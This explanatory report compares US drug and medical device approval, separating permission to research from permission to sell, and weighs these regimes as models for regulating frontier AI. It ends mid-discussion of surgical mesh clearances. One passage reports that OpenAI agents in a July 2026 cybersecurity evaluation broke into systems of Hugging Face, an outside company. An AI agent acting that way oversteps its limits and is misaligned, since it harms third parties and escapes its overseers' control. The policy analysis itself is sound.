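# Approving products for sale while research continues: drug, device and aircraft regulation as models for AI

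## What does it mean to gate sale but permit research?

In the United States, a pharmaceutical company may give an unapproved drug to volunteers in a clinical trial, but it may not sell that drug to a patient. Medical device and aircraft law similarly let a manufacturer implant a new heart valve in trial participants, or fly a prototype with a test crew, before regulators approve the product for sale. Some researchers and advocacy groups want to regulate advanced AI in the same way, so that a developer could build and study a system but would need an authority's approval before offering it to the public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called for such a system in October 2026, as Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). In July, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had already said that the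 administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

### Two legal acts

The law treats testing a product and selling it as separate acts, each with its own conditions. A *release gate* is a rule that nobody may sell a product or offer it to the public until an authority has agreed. For American drugs, this rule is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), which bars companies from shipping a new drug between states without an approved application. A company seeks approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by filing a new drug application, which FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* describes as the formal proposal to approve a drug for sale.

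A *research permission* is legal permission, usually with conditions, to develop and test a product that its maker may not yet sell. For drugs, this is an Investigational New Drug application (IND), which the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, describes as a request for permission to give an investigational drug to humans. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* part, a drug with an IND in effect is exempt from the approval requirement, and its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) may ship it for clinical investigation.

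Most of the conditions attached to that exemption keep a trial from turning into a sale. The sponsor may not distribute the drug commercially, test market it, or prolong a trial once the results look sufficient for a marketing application. It may publish its findings, but it may not promote the drug as safe or effective. To charge for the drug in a trial, it needs the FDA's written authorisation and must show that the drug is so extraordinarily expensive that the trial could not go ahead unless the sponsor charged for the drug. It may then recover only direct costs.

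Permitting research and approving sale also call for different judgements. When the FDA reviews a first human trial, it looks mainly at the safety and rights of the volunteers, and it can let the trial begin without judging whether the drug works. It can also stop a trial, or keep one from starting, with an order called a clinical hold. The rules tighten as the research comes closer to people. A drug meant only for test tubes or laboratory animals falls outside the IND rules if whoever ships it meets certain conditions. Permitting drug research can therefore involve close supervision. Anyone who proposes the same split for AI has to say whether AI research would be as free as work in a test tube or as closely supervised as a trial on people.

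### Approval and its neighbours

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines *approval regulation* as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before some later step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Many other rules apply between the laboratory and the market, but they lack the required testing, the regulator's power to block the step, or both.

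| Kind of rule | What the firm must do | What the authority can do before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Test the product and submit the results | Refuse, and so keep the product off the market |
| Notification | Tell the authority what it plans to do | Prepare, or ask questions |
| Disclosure | Report or publish set information, such as test results | Check that the information is there |
| Licensing of firms | Qualify as a fit operator | Refuse the firm a licence, without judging each product |
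| Liability | Compensate people whom the product harms | Nothing; courts act after the harm |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, belongs in the disclosure row. Developers of certain powerful models had to report test results to the government, but this duty did not give the government power to block a model. The European Union's AI Act requires some high-risk systems to be assessed for conformity with standards before they go into use. Carpenter and Ezell cite this requirement as a control on market entry that differs from approval as they define it. Terms are used more loosely in the AI debate than in this table. "Licensing" may refer to firms or to products, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the phrase "licensing and certification framework" for approval regulation itself.

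Governments can also combine these tools or move from a weak one to a strong one. The first general US drug law, in 1906, let the federal government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI* (2025) outlines a similar path for AI. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each one, and might eventually need prior approval. *Safe before sale* (2023), for which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 20 experts, recommends using most of the tools at once: notice of large training runs, disclosure, outside audits, clearer liability and an approval gate before models reach the market.

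### Why the test and the veto need each other

A regulator needs both the power to demand tests and the power to veto a sale. Without test data it would have to guess, and without a veto it would depend on the firm to take bad results seriously. Carpenter and Ezell argue that each power also makes the other stronger. Because the FDA needs particular results to make its decision, it has both a reason and the leverage to set rules for how firms run their experiments and to check that they follow them. The veto also leads firms to run more experiments than they would choose to, because a regulator usually wants more proof than a firm would want for itself. Most of the system's cost comes from those experiments rather than from the agency's decision.

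Drug companies also have a longer-term reason to behave well on the product now under review. They earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company will soon need the regulator's approval again. A good reputation with the agency can improve the odds of approval and shorten the wait.

Some evidence fits the idea that a regulator loses leverage over a company once it approves a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%. The FDA can still withdraw a drug at that point, but it has already granted the approval that the company most wanted. The figure doesn't prove that lost leverage caused the shortfall, since some studies may have needed more than five years.

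AI developers already test their models before release, but they mostly judge the results themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale, which means that with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that release required stronger safeguards. Under approval regulation, an authority would make the final decision instead of the company.

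### What approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because several other conditions hold. Among them, the regulator can identify the product, since a drug is a particular molecule and the experiences of the thousands of patients who take it are similar enough to combine. The regulator can also identify the firms, because drug development is expensive and a company must claim a patent on its molecule to profit fully from it.

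Other tests check for known risks. Doctors have long known that many drugs can harm the liver. They can measure the damage and use large trials to estimate how often it will occur. Drug and device regulators judge a product against its *intended use*, the purpose its maker claims for it, which narrows what needs to be tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that testing can't be narrowed in this way for foundation models, its term for general-purpose AI models.

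Regulators must also be able to see that testing and development are happening. A drug trial involves hospitals, funders and outside statisticians as well as the FDA, so a firm would struggle to run one in secret. Finally, somebody has to enforce the ban on unapproved products, and the FDA has a lot of help. Health insurers pay only for treatments on their lists, licensed professionals control prescriptions, and drug enforcement agencies pursue illegal producers. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that all this is easier in an industry with few firms, but say nobody has proved it.

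Carpenter and Ezell found that the drug approval model fits AI poorly in several places. Users and other companies can modify a model after its release, which makes it hard to say when it has become a new product. Developers are well known for now, but their number could grow if training becomes cheaper. Carpenter and Ezell worried most about enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They did not conclude that approval was impossible, and they noted that drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form.

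Lawmakers can set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. This is practical because training the most capable models takes large data centres, which outsiders may be able to detect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples, 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's executive order and 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers can also base a threshold on the cost of training, as SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, did with a threshold of $100 million. Computation and cost are easy to measure, but they are only rough proxies for danger.

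### Where a gate could stand in the life of a model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists largely of *weights*, a huge set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. During training, chips in a data centre run the model on vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The developer then trains it further, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model.

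Developers test models during and after training. They measure what a model can do and have people try to provoke harmful behaviour from it, which is known as red teaming. The next stage is often *internal deployment*, in which the developer uses the model in its own work, for example to write software or run experiments, before or without public release. This is partly a test and partly ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

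Release takes two main forms. A *hosted model* stays on the developer's servers and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone may download, run and alter on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

An authority could place a gate at any of these steps. Mark and Scher consider gates at training, at the release of weights, and at access through an API, the interface by which other software uses a hosted model. A model that its developer used only in-house would meet only the first. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts its main gate before the market because it sees this as the most obvious point at which risks can spread. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's own safeguards into three stages: containment during research,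 close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after external release. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would put a checkpoint inside research, but it would be an approval gate only if someone outside the company could reject the documentation.

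Drug law uses "research" for work on the product, including trials. Mark and Scher distinguish *development*, the engineering of a model, from *research*, the scientific discoveries behind it, and they discuss government secrecy for some of that research, modeled on nuclear physics. Below, "research" covers both unless a source distinguishes them. Internal deployment doesn't fit neatly into either category. A drug company gets little except data from an unapproved drug, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

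### Why the split appeals to people who worry about a race

A company that releases a better model before its rivals can win customers and investment, so every company has a motive to cut its testing short. If they all needed approval from the same authority before release, a company that skimped on tests would risk refusal and gain less by hurrying. Its research could continue in the meantime, so the country could slow the rush to market without giving up its place in AI research. Hinton's position is similar. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese article on the October interview, he believes AI development will not stop and wants companies to prove their systems safe before launch.

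This is a hypothesis, supported so far mostly by argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that regulating development need not prevent research, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which left room for work on chemical defence. The precedent is loose, because the treaty bans a class of weapons outright, while a release gate is meant to let approved products through. Mark and Scher claim that a gate could also help national competitiveness by keeping valuable technology from rivals. That seems most plausible for open-weight models, since the developer of a hosted model keeps the weights anyway.

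Whether a gate on sale would restrain the AI race depends on what the leader stands to gain. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that the leader gains a strong advantage through recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If Bostrom is right, the most valuable use of a new model may be inside the company that made it, and a gate on release would not stop the main race. If the gain is mostly commercial, the gate would restrain the race, but research might then suffer because sales help to pay for it. Carpenter and Ezell add that countries with rules that are cheaper to comply with may attract laboratories and data centres, in which case a gate would push some research abroad.

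## How can a drug be tested on people before it may be sold?

A company must apply to the FDA before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bans shipping unapproved drugs but includes an exemption for research. Under the exemption, a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the sponsor's submission unless the agency objects. Selling the drug requires the FDA's approval, so if the agency never replied to either request, the company could test the drug but not sell it.

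### What the sponsor files

In its submission for a trial, the IND, the sponsor has to explain why it thinks the drug is reasonably safe to try on people. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the IND to include the results of laboratory and animal tests, the drug's composition and how it is made, and whatever the sponsor knows about earlier human use, including whether any country has withdrawn the drug. Each planned study needs a protocol that sets out who can take part, what doses they will get and what doctors will monitor. The investigators, the doctors who run the trial, usually receive a brochure on the drug's known effects and risks.

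The rules require less at the start of research than later. The protocol for a first trial can be an outline, with full detail only where the volunteers' safety depends on it, and final manufacturing specifications can wait until the end of the research. Many companies send more than they need to. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who heads the agency's centre for biological products, blames unclear guidance and fear of a clinical hold. The FDA estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data that a first trial requires.

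In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme in which research institutions help companies prepare their INDs and the agency reviews each part as it is finished. The 30-day clock will still start only when the whole IND has been submitted, according to *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Mikhail argues for the pilot by saying that first-phase trials can take up to two years in the United States and take nine months in China. He compares a maximum for the United States with a single figure for China, so the usual gap may be smaller. Some of the delays he lists, such as ethics review, contracts with hospitals and recruitment, also come after the FDA has let a trial proceed.

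### Who else must agree, and who can stop a trial

An institutional review board, an ethics committee independent of the FDA, must approve each study and keep it under review. Investigators must tell participants that the drug is experimental and obtain their consent. The law allows narrow exceptions, for instance where consent isn't feasible. One exception covers emergency research on people unable to consent. For this research, the sponsor needs written authorisation from the FDA before starting and can't proceed merely because the FDA hasn't objected.

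The ethics board becomes more important as a research programme goes on. Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor can add a new study without a second 30-day wait, as soon as it has sent the protocol to the FDA and the board has approved it. Only the board has to approve these later studies in advance, and the FDA relies on its power to intervene.

That power is the clinical hold, which the FDA can impose at any time. It can hold a first-phase trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, if the brochure is misleading, or if the IND contains too little information to judge the danger. In later phases it can also hold a trial if the design is clearly too weak to answer the question. During a hold nobody new may join, and people already in the trial normally stop taking the drug. Anything short of a hold is advice that the sponsor may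 ignore.

A hold also reverses the default. The FDA has 30 days to answer a complete request to lift the hold, but the trial can't resume if the agency misses that deadline.

To use this power well, the FDA needs to hear about problems quickly, and it hears about most of them from the sponsor. The sponsor must report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction within 7 days if there is reason to suspect the drug caused it. It has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions, or animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people. If it fails to report, the FDA can terminate the IND.

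The FDA can also terminate an IND if the sponsor uses the trial to sell the drug. The few sponsors allowed to charge participants must show that the drug could offer a significant advantage over existing treatments, and an independent accountant must approve their figures.

### More people at each phase

Drug trials usually run in three phases, which can overlap. The participant numbers below are the typical ones in the Code of Federal Regulations. The success rates are from an analysis of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020 by two data companies and BIO, a biotechnology trade group.

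| Stage | Main purpose | Usual number of participants | Share that goes on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Learn how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as doses rise | 20 to 80 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | See whether the drug works against a particular disease, and find common short-term side effects | Up to several hundred | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Gather enough evidence to weigh benefits against risks | Several hundred to several thousand | 58% |
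| Marketing application | Decide whether the company may sell the drug | None | 91% |

Out of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 15 reach phase 3 and 8 reach the market. The FDA's final decision eliminates fewer than one of the 100. Companies drop nearly all the others that don't reach the market, because the results disappoint or the money would be better spent elsewhere. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's view that an approval system has most of its effect through the experiments it makes companies run.

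The FDA and the sponsor can agree in advance on what those experiments should be. They often meet at the end of phase 2, before the sponsor commits to the most expensive trials. If they agree in writing on a trial's design and size, the FDA can't change the agreement on its own once testing begins, unless it identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. The sponsor therefore knows roughly what evidence will count before it pays for the trial.

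### What the FDA decides before sale

A marketing application contains full reports of the trials and describes the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA must refuse it if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or if there is too little information to tell, so the burden of proof is on the company. The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its label claims. The U.S. Code defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug works as claimed.

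A controlled trial compares people who take the drug with people who take something else or nothing. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that it is hard to know what the drug did without that comparison. Patients may get better because the disease changed course on its own or because they expected to improve, and doctors may see the improvement they hope for. Assigning patients at random and hiding who received which treatment reduces these errors. The FDA sometimes accepts a comparison with patients outside the trial, but it wants the normal course of the disease to be well known and the drug's effect to be too large for bias to explain.

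Every drug has side effects, so a drug counts as "safe" if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. A riskier drug needs a larger and more certain benefit. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) uses this standard to criticise AI policy as preoccupied with harm. If all AI systems carry some risk, a regulator without evidence of their benefits can't tell which risks are worth taking.

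The amount of evidence that counts as substantial has changed. The FDA had usually expected two well-controlled trials, although the law allows one with confirmatory evidence where the science supports it. McCool's *FDA sets one pivotal trial as new default standard for regulatory approvals* reports that the agency's leaders announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that one trial with such evidence would generally be enough. In June the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance, which the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes as widening what had been an exception. Companies with a single trial will generally have to show either that it is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is "strong", according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating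 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Congress did not have to amend the definition for any of this. An AI law that required "adequate" evidence of safety would similarly let its regulator raise or lower the amount of evidence it expects.

The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide, or longer if the applicant agrees, but the agency works to targets of about ten months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one. It doesn't always meet them. By the end of October 2008 it had missed 32 of 159 deadlines, according to Practical Neurology's *FDA Approves More Drugs in '08*. If a decision is late, the company still can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

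When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it is often demanding more or better evidence. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) covers 302 applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 on the first attempt and another 71 after the companies reapplied.

The process is slow and expensive. In BIO's analysis, successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from phase 1 to approval. The time varies with how much evidence the FDA wants. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, studied the 20 new drugs approved in 2008 and found that clinical development took a median of 7.5 years under standard review and 5.1 years under faster programmes. The drugs in faster programmes had also been tested for effectiveness in far fewer patients,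 a median of 104 compared with 580.

Cost estimates vary more. In 2020, Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten estimated a median of $985 million per approved drug, including the cost of failures and of tying up capital for years. They had public data for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues had estimated an average of $2.6 billion, using confidential figures from ten companies. Both estimates include the cost of discovering and developing a drug, much of which a company would have to pay even without a regulator.

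### How research came under federal control

The United States controlled the sale of drugs long before it seriously controlled their testing. The 1906 law covered only adulterated and mislabelled drugs, and did not require companies to show that their products were safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and nobody tested the mixture for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution", which would have been legal.

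Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717*, which became law on 25 June 1938. It required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The requirement was weaker than today's because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted, much as an IND does now. The law also exempted drugs for investigational use, with conditions so light that a company could distribute an experimental drug to doctors across the country without telling the FDA about the trial.

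Thalidomide exposed the danger in that exemption. The German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations, most visibly of the arms and legs, in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and asked for more evidence each time the 60 days were running out. Merrell still had no approval when Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961.

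The approval requirement had kept the drug off the market, but it had already reached American patients. While waiting for approval, Merrell had supplied more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors as an investigational drug. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 people, including several hundred pregnant women. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental. Merrell told its salesmen to assure doctors that they need not report their results, so the testing looked more like advance marketing than research. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, some of them to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. When the agency tried to recover the tablets in 1962, some doctors had no record of who had taken them.

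Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments that October. They are best known for requiring proof that a drug works and for replacing automatic approval with explicit approval by the FDA. Economists still argue about how much useful innovation this prevented. The amendments also put conditions on research that closely match Merrell's failings. The FDA could now require reports of animal tests before any trial on people, and records of the results afterwards. It could require each investigator to sign an agreement to supervise the patients and not to pass the drug on. Sponsors had to make sure that investigators obtained consent, with limited exceptions.

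Merrell's programme shows that a company that is not allowed to sell a product can still distribute it widely and call this a study. An AI law that required approval for releases but exempted "research previews", without limiting their size or purpose, would allow the same thing.

### When a permitted trial goes wrong

Research conditions can fail too, and the best-known case is a British trial in 2006. A small German company, TeGenero, had developed TGN1412, an antibody that activates certain immune cells, as a possible treatment for leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Britain's medicines regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the first human trial. This was stricter than the American system, which lets a trial begin if the regulator does not object. On 13 March, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, staff gave the drug to six healthy men and a placebo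 to two others.

The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes all six men were seriously ill from a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use as signals, and their organs began to fail. Intensive care saved their lives. One man lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

The regulator's investigation found no fault in the trial's conduct or the drug's manufacture that could explain the reaction. The animal tests had misled everyone because, as scientists later worked out, some of the immune cells that TGN1412 stimulates in people lack its target in the monkeys used. More paperwork would probably not have caught this, since the sponsor and the reviewers were relying on the same misleading evidence. A slower schedule would have helped, because staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart and the sixth had his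 infusion before the first became ill. If they had waited longer after the first man, he might have been the only one harmed.

A British expert group recommended longer gaps between volunteers and more cautious starting doses. For drugs like this one, it wanted researchers to work out the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, as well as the largest dose that seemed safe in animals. The method is still developing, and the FDA has issued new draft guidance on using computer models for that calculation.

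The research conditions did limit the harm. Only six people had received the drug, all of them consenting adults in a building with an intensive care unit. But they had consented based on a risk assessment that was wrong, for a fee of about £2,000 each. TeGenero had insured the trial for £2 million and was insolvent within months, so the men had to pursue compensation from what remained. The harm was contained because a trial drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, whereas an AI system that escapes from a test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

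### Between research and sale

The law offers several ways to give drugs to patients who can't wait for approval. The oldest is *expanded access*, under which a company gives an investigational drug to patients as treatment. The patients must have a serious disease, no comparable alternative and no way to join a trial. The FDA and an ethics board review requests, and the FDA allows almost all of them. The FDA mainly worries that patients who can get the drug this way won't join a trial that might give them a placebo. A company that wants to charge for the drug under the largest expanded access programmes must therefore show that enough people have enrolled in its trials and that the drug is still moving towards approval.

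*Right-to-try*, a federal law from 2018, removes the FDA and the ethics board from the decision. A patient with a life-threatening disease who has exhausted the approved options and can't join a trial can ask a company directly for a drug that has completed phase 1. The company may refuse, as it may under expanded access. Its willingness to supply the drug usually matters more than the FDA's permission, because the FDA was already allowing nearly every request before the law passed.

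An *emergency use authorisation* reaches many more people. After the government declares an emergency, the FDA can let doctors and hospitals use an unapproved product if it may be effective, its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine reached the American public this way in December 2020, after a trial with more than 40,000 participants, and received full approval eight months later. The standard can also let through ineffective products. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19, then revoked the authorisation in June when trials found no benefit.

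*Accelerated approval*, which began in 1992, lets a company sell a drug provisionally on the basis of a surrogate measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of proof that patients live longer or feel better. The FDA must think the measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and the company must run further trials to confirm that benefit. According to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, the pathway has brought in transformative cancer treatments, but critics object that confirmatory trials run late and that drugs stay on sale too long after those trials fail.

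### Whether companies finish the promised studies

Accelerated approval depends on companies keeping their promise to complete follow-up studies after they have begun to earn money from the drug. The AI Now Institute also thinks the FDA has less leverage after approval. The record on these studies gives this view some support, though the figures measure different things.

Moore and Furberg's study of the drugs approved in 2008 is the source of the figure mentioned earlier, that companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments by 2013. Companies had submitted results for 8 more, which the FDA was still reviewing. The other 51, or 60%, had no finished study after five years. For drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* counted 331 voluntary commitments, only 33 of which were for new clinical trials. The FDA had to publish the status of 27 of those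 trials, but the public record had no up-to-date status for 12 of the 27.

Voluntary commitments are the weakest kind of promise, but the FDA can also impose *postmarketing requirements*, which are binding and have deadlines, as *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* explains. The confirmatory trials for accelerated approval are compulsory and appear to have a better record than voluntary commitments. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the FDA had classed 64% of 144 such studies as closed by December 2008. But "closed" included studies that the FDA had decided were no longer needed or feasible, so companies probably completed a smaller share to its satisfaction.

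*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* gives more recent figures for American accelerated approvals of cancer drugs based on trials with no comparison group. Of the 67 approvals that still awaited confirmation, 18 were past the deadline for their confirmatory trials. By the end of August 2025, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 23 others, after an average of five years on the market and, in the slowest case, more than ten. Some of that time is unavoidable, since a trial that measures survival takes years, but patients and insurers were paying for the drugs throughout.

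Withdrawing an approval can be slow even after the trial results are known. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw approval, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals. It also let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants one, while the company still needs the agency's approval.

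## How do medical devices reach the market with less testing?

The FDA expects clinical trials of a new drug before it goes on sale, but it lets most new medical devices onto the market without any. The agency regulated 248,400 devices in 2024, from bandages to pacemakers, according to its *CDRH Annual Report 2024*. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, it sorts devices by risk and asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

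### Three classes and four routes to market

The FDA assigns each type of device, rather than each product, to one of three classes. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* puts the number of types at about 1,700. Class I covers devices with little potential for harm, such as elastic bandages. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs and some pregnancy tests. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, usually sustain life, are implanted or could cause unreasonable harm. Undated FDA figures put 47% of devices in class I, 43% in class II and 10% in class III.

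The least demanding route is exemption. The manufacturer registers with the FDA and lists the device, but needs no permission to sell it. About 95% of class I devices are exempt, so at least 45% of all devices can go on sale without a review.

Most other devices need *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the 1938 Act. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. Under the legal test described in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source, or be supported by data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Only a small percentage of these applications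 need clinical data. Although the application is legally termed a notification, the company can't sell the device until the FDA agrees that it is equivalent, so 510(k) clearance is a release gate.

A device with no predicate automatically falls into class III, however low its risk. The company can then make a *De Novo* request asking the FDA to move the device to class I or II. The company must show that the general rules for devices, with special controls such as labelling or follow-up studies if necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, later devices can use this one as their predicate.

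The remaining class III devices need *premarket approval*. This route is the most similar to drug approval because the company must show, with evidence about the device itself, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. That evidence normally includes human trials.

| Route | What the company must show | Review time | New authorisations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing in advance | None | None needed |
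| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one on the market | About 156 days on average | 3,238 (98%) |
| De Novo | General rules and special controls are enough to manage the risks of a new type of device | Target of 150 days, excluding time spent waiting for the company | 27 (1%) |
| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence | About 599 days on average | 41 (1%) |

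The counts come from *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the percentages cover only these routes. The two averages are for the first half of 2026 and come from an analysis by the investment bank BTIG, which MedTech Dive (2026) reported. A few very slow cases raised the average for premarket approval, which was about 402 days in 2025.

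Even the short route depends on having enough reviewers. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives an average of 139 days for 510(k) applications received in fiscal year 2024, against a goal of 124. The agency cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was trying to hire more than 2,000 people.

### Research rules that follow the risk

Device law also adjusts its control of research to the risk, much more than drug law does. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* are meant to preserve "optimum freedom for scientific investigators" as far as public health and ethical standards allow. An *Investigational Device Exemption* (IDE) lets a company ship an unapproved device for a study on people.

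A *significant-risk* study needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics board. The category covers any device that could seriously harm a participant, which may include implants, devices that support life, and devices of substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment. The sponsor submits its earlier test results, its manufacturing methods, and an analysis of the risks and how it will reduce them. As with a drug trial, the study may start after 30 days if the FDA hasn't objected.

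A device study without significant risk needs approval only from an ethics board. The sponsor doesn't apply to the FDA, because the regulation treats the study as already having an approved investigational device exemption. The sponsor must still label the device as investigational, monitor the study, keep records and obtain participants' informed consent. Hong (2022) lists examples of such devices, including dental fillings made from traditional materials, jaundice monitors for infants and low-power lasers for pain.

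Some studies are exempt from nearly all of these rules. One example is a study of a non-invasive diagnostic test, provided that doctors confirm its results with an established method before relying on them. Another is a survey of which marketed device consumers prefer, if it puts nobody at risk and isn't meant to test safety or effectiveness.

The sponsor first judges whether a study is risky. The ethics board can disagree, and the FDA can overrule both. But if the sponsor and the board agree that the risk is low, nobody files an application with the FDA, so the agency may not review the study before it begins.

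As in drug trials, the sponsor may not promote or test market the product. It must also stop the study promptly if the data show that a class III device can't qualify for approval. Charging rules are looser than for drugs, since the sponsor may recover its research and development costs as well as the cost of making the device.

The rules also let sponsors improve a device while they are testing it. If the results suggest a change that doesn't affect the basic design or principles of operation, the sponsor can make it and tell the FDA within five working days. Larger changes need approval first. AI developers change their models far more often than device makers change their devices, so a similar rule would suit them better than one that required a new application for every version.

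An AI regulator could use the same arrangement. It would review experiments that might do serious harm, such as tests of a model's ability to break into computer systems, and leave the rest to a board like those that review medical studies. The definition of significant risk would have to include danger to outsiders, because the device rules cover only danger to participants. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

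### How small steps add up

A new device cleared by comparison may differ slightly from its predicate, which differed slightly from an earlier one, until the latest device has little in common with the first. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) call this *predicate creep* in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*. Also, if nobody properly tested the first device, every later one can be as safe as its predicate without anyone knowing how safe that is.

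Surgical mesh has both problems. It is a sheet of netting or tissue that surgeons implant to support weakened parts of the body, for instance after a hernia. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, took the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and traced their predicates, then the predicates of those, as far back as the public records allowed.

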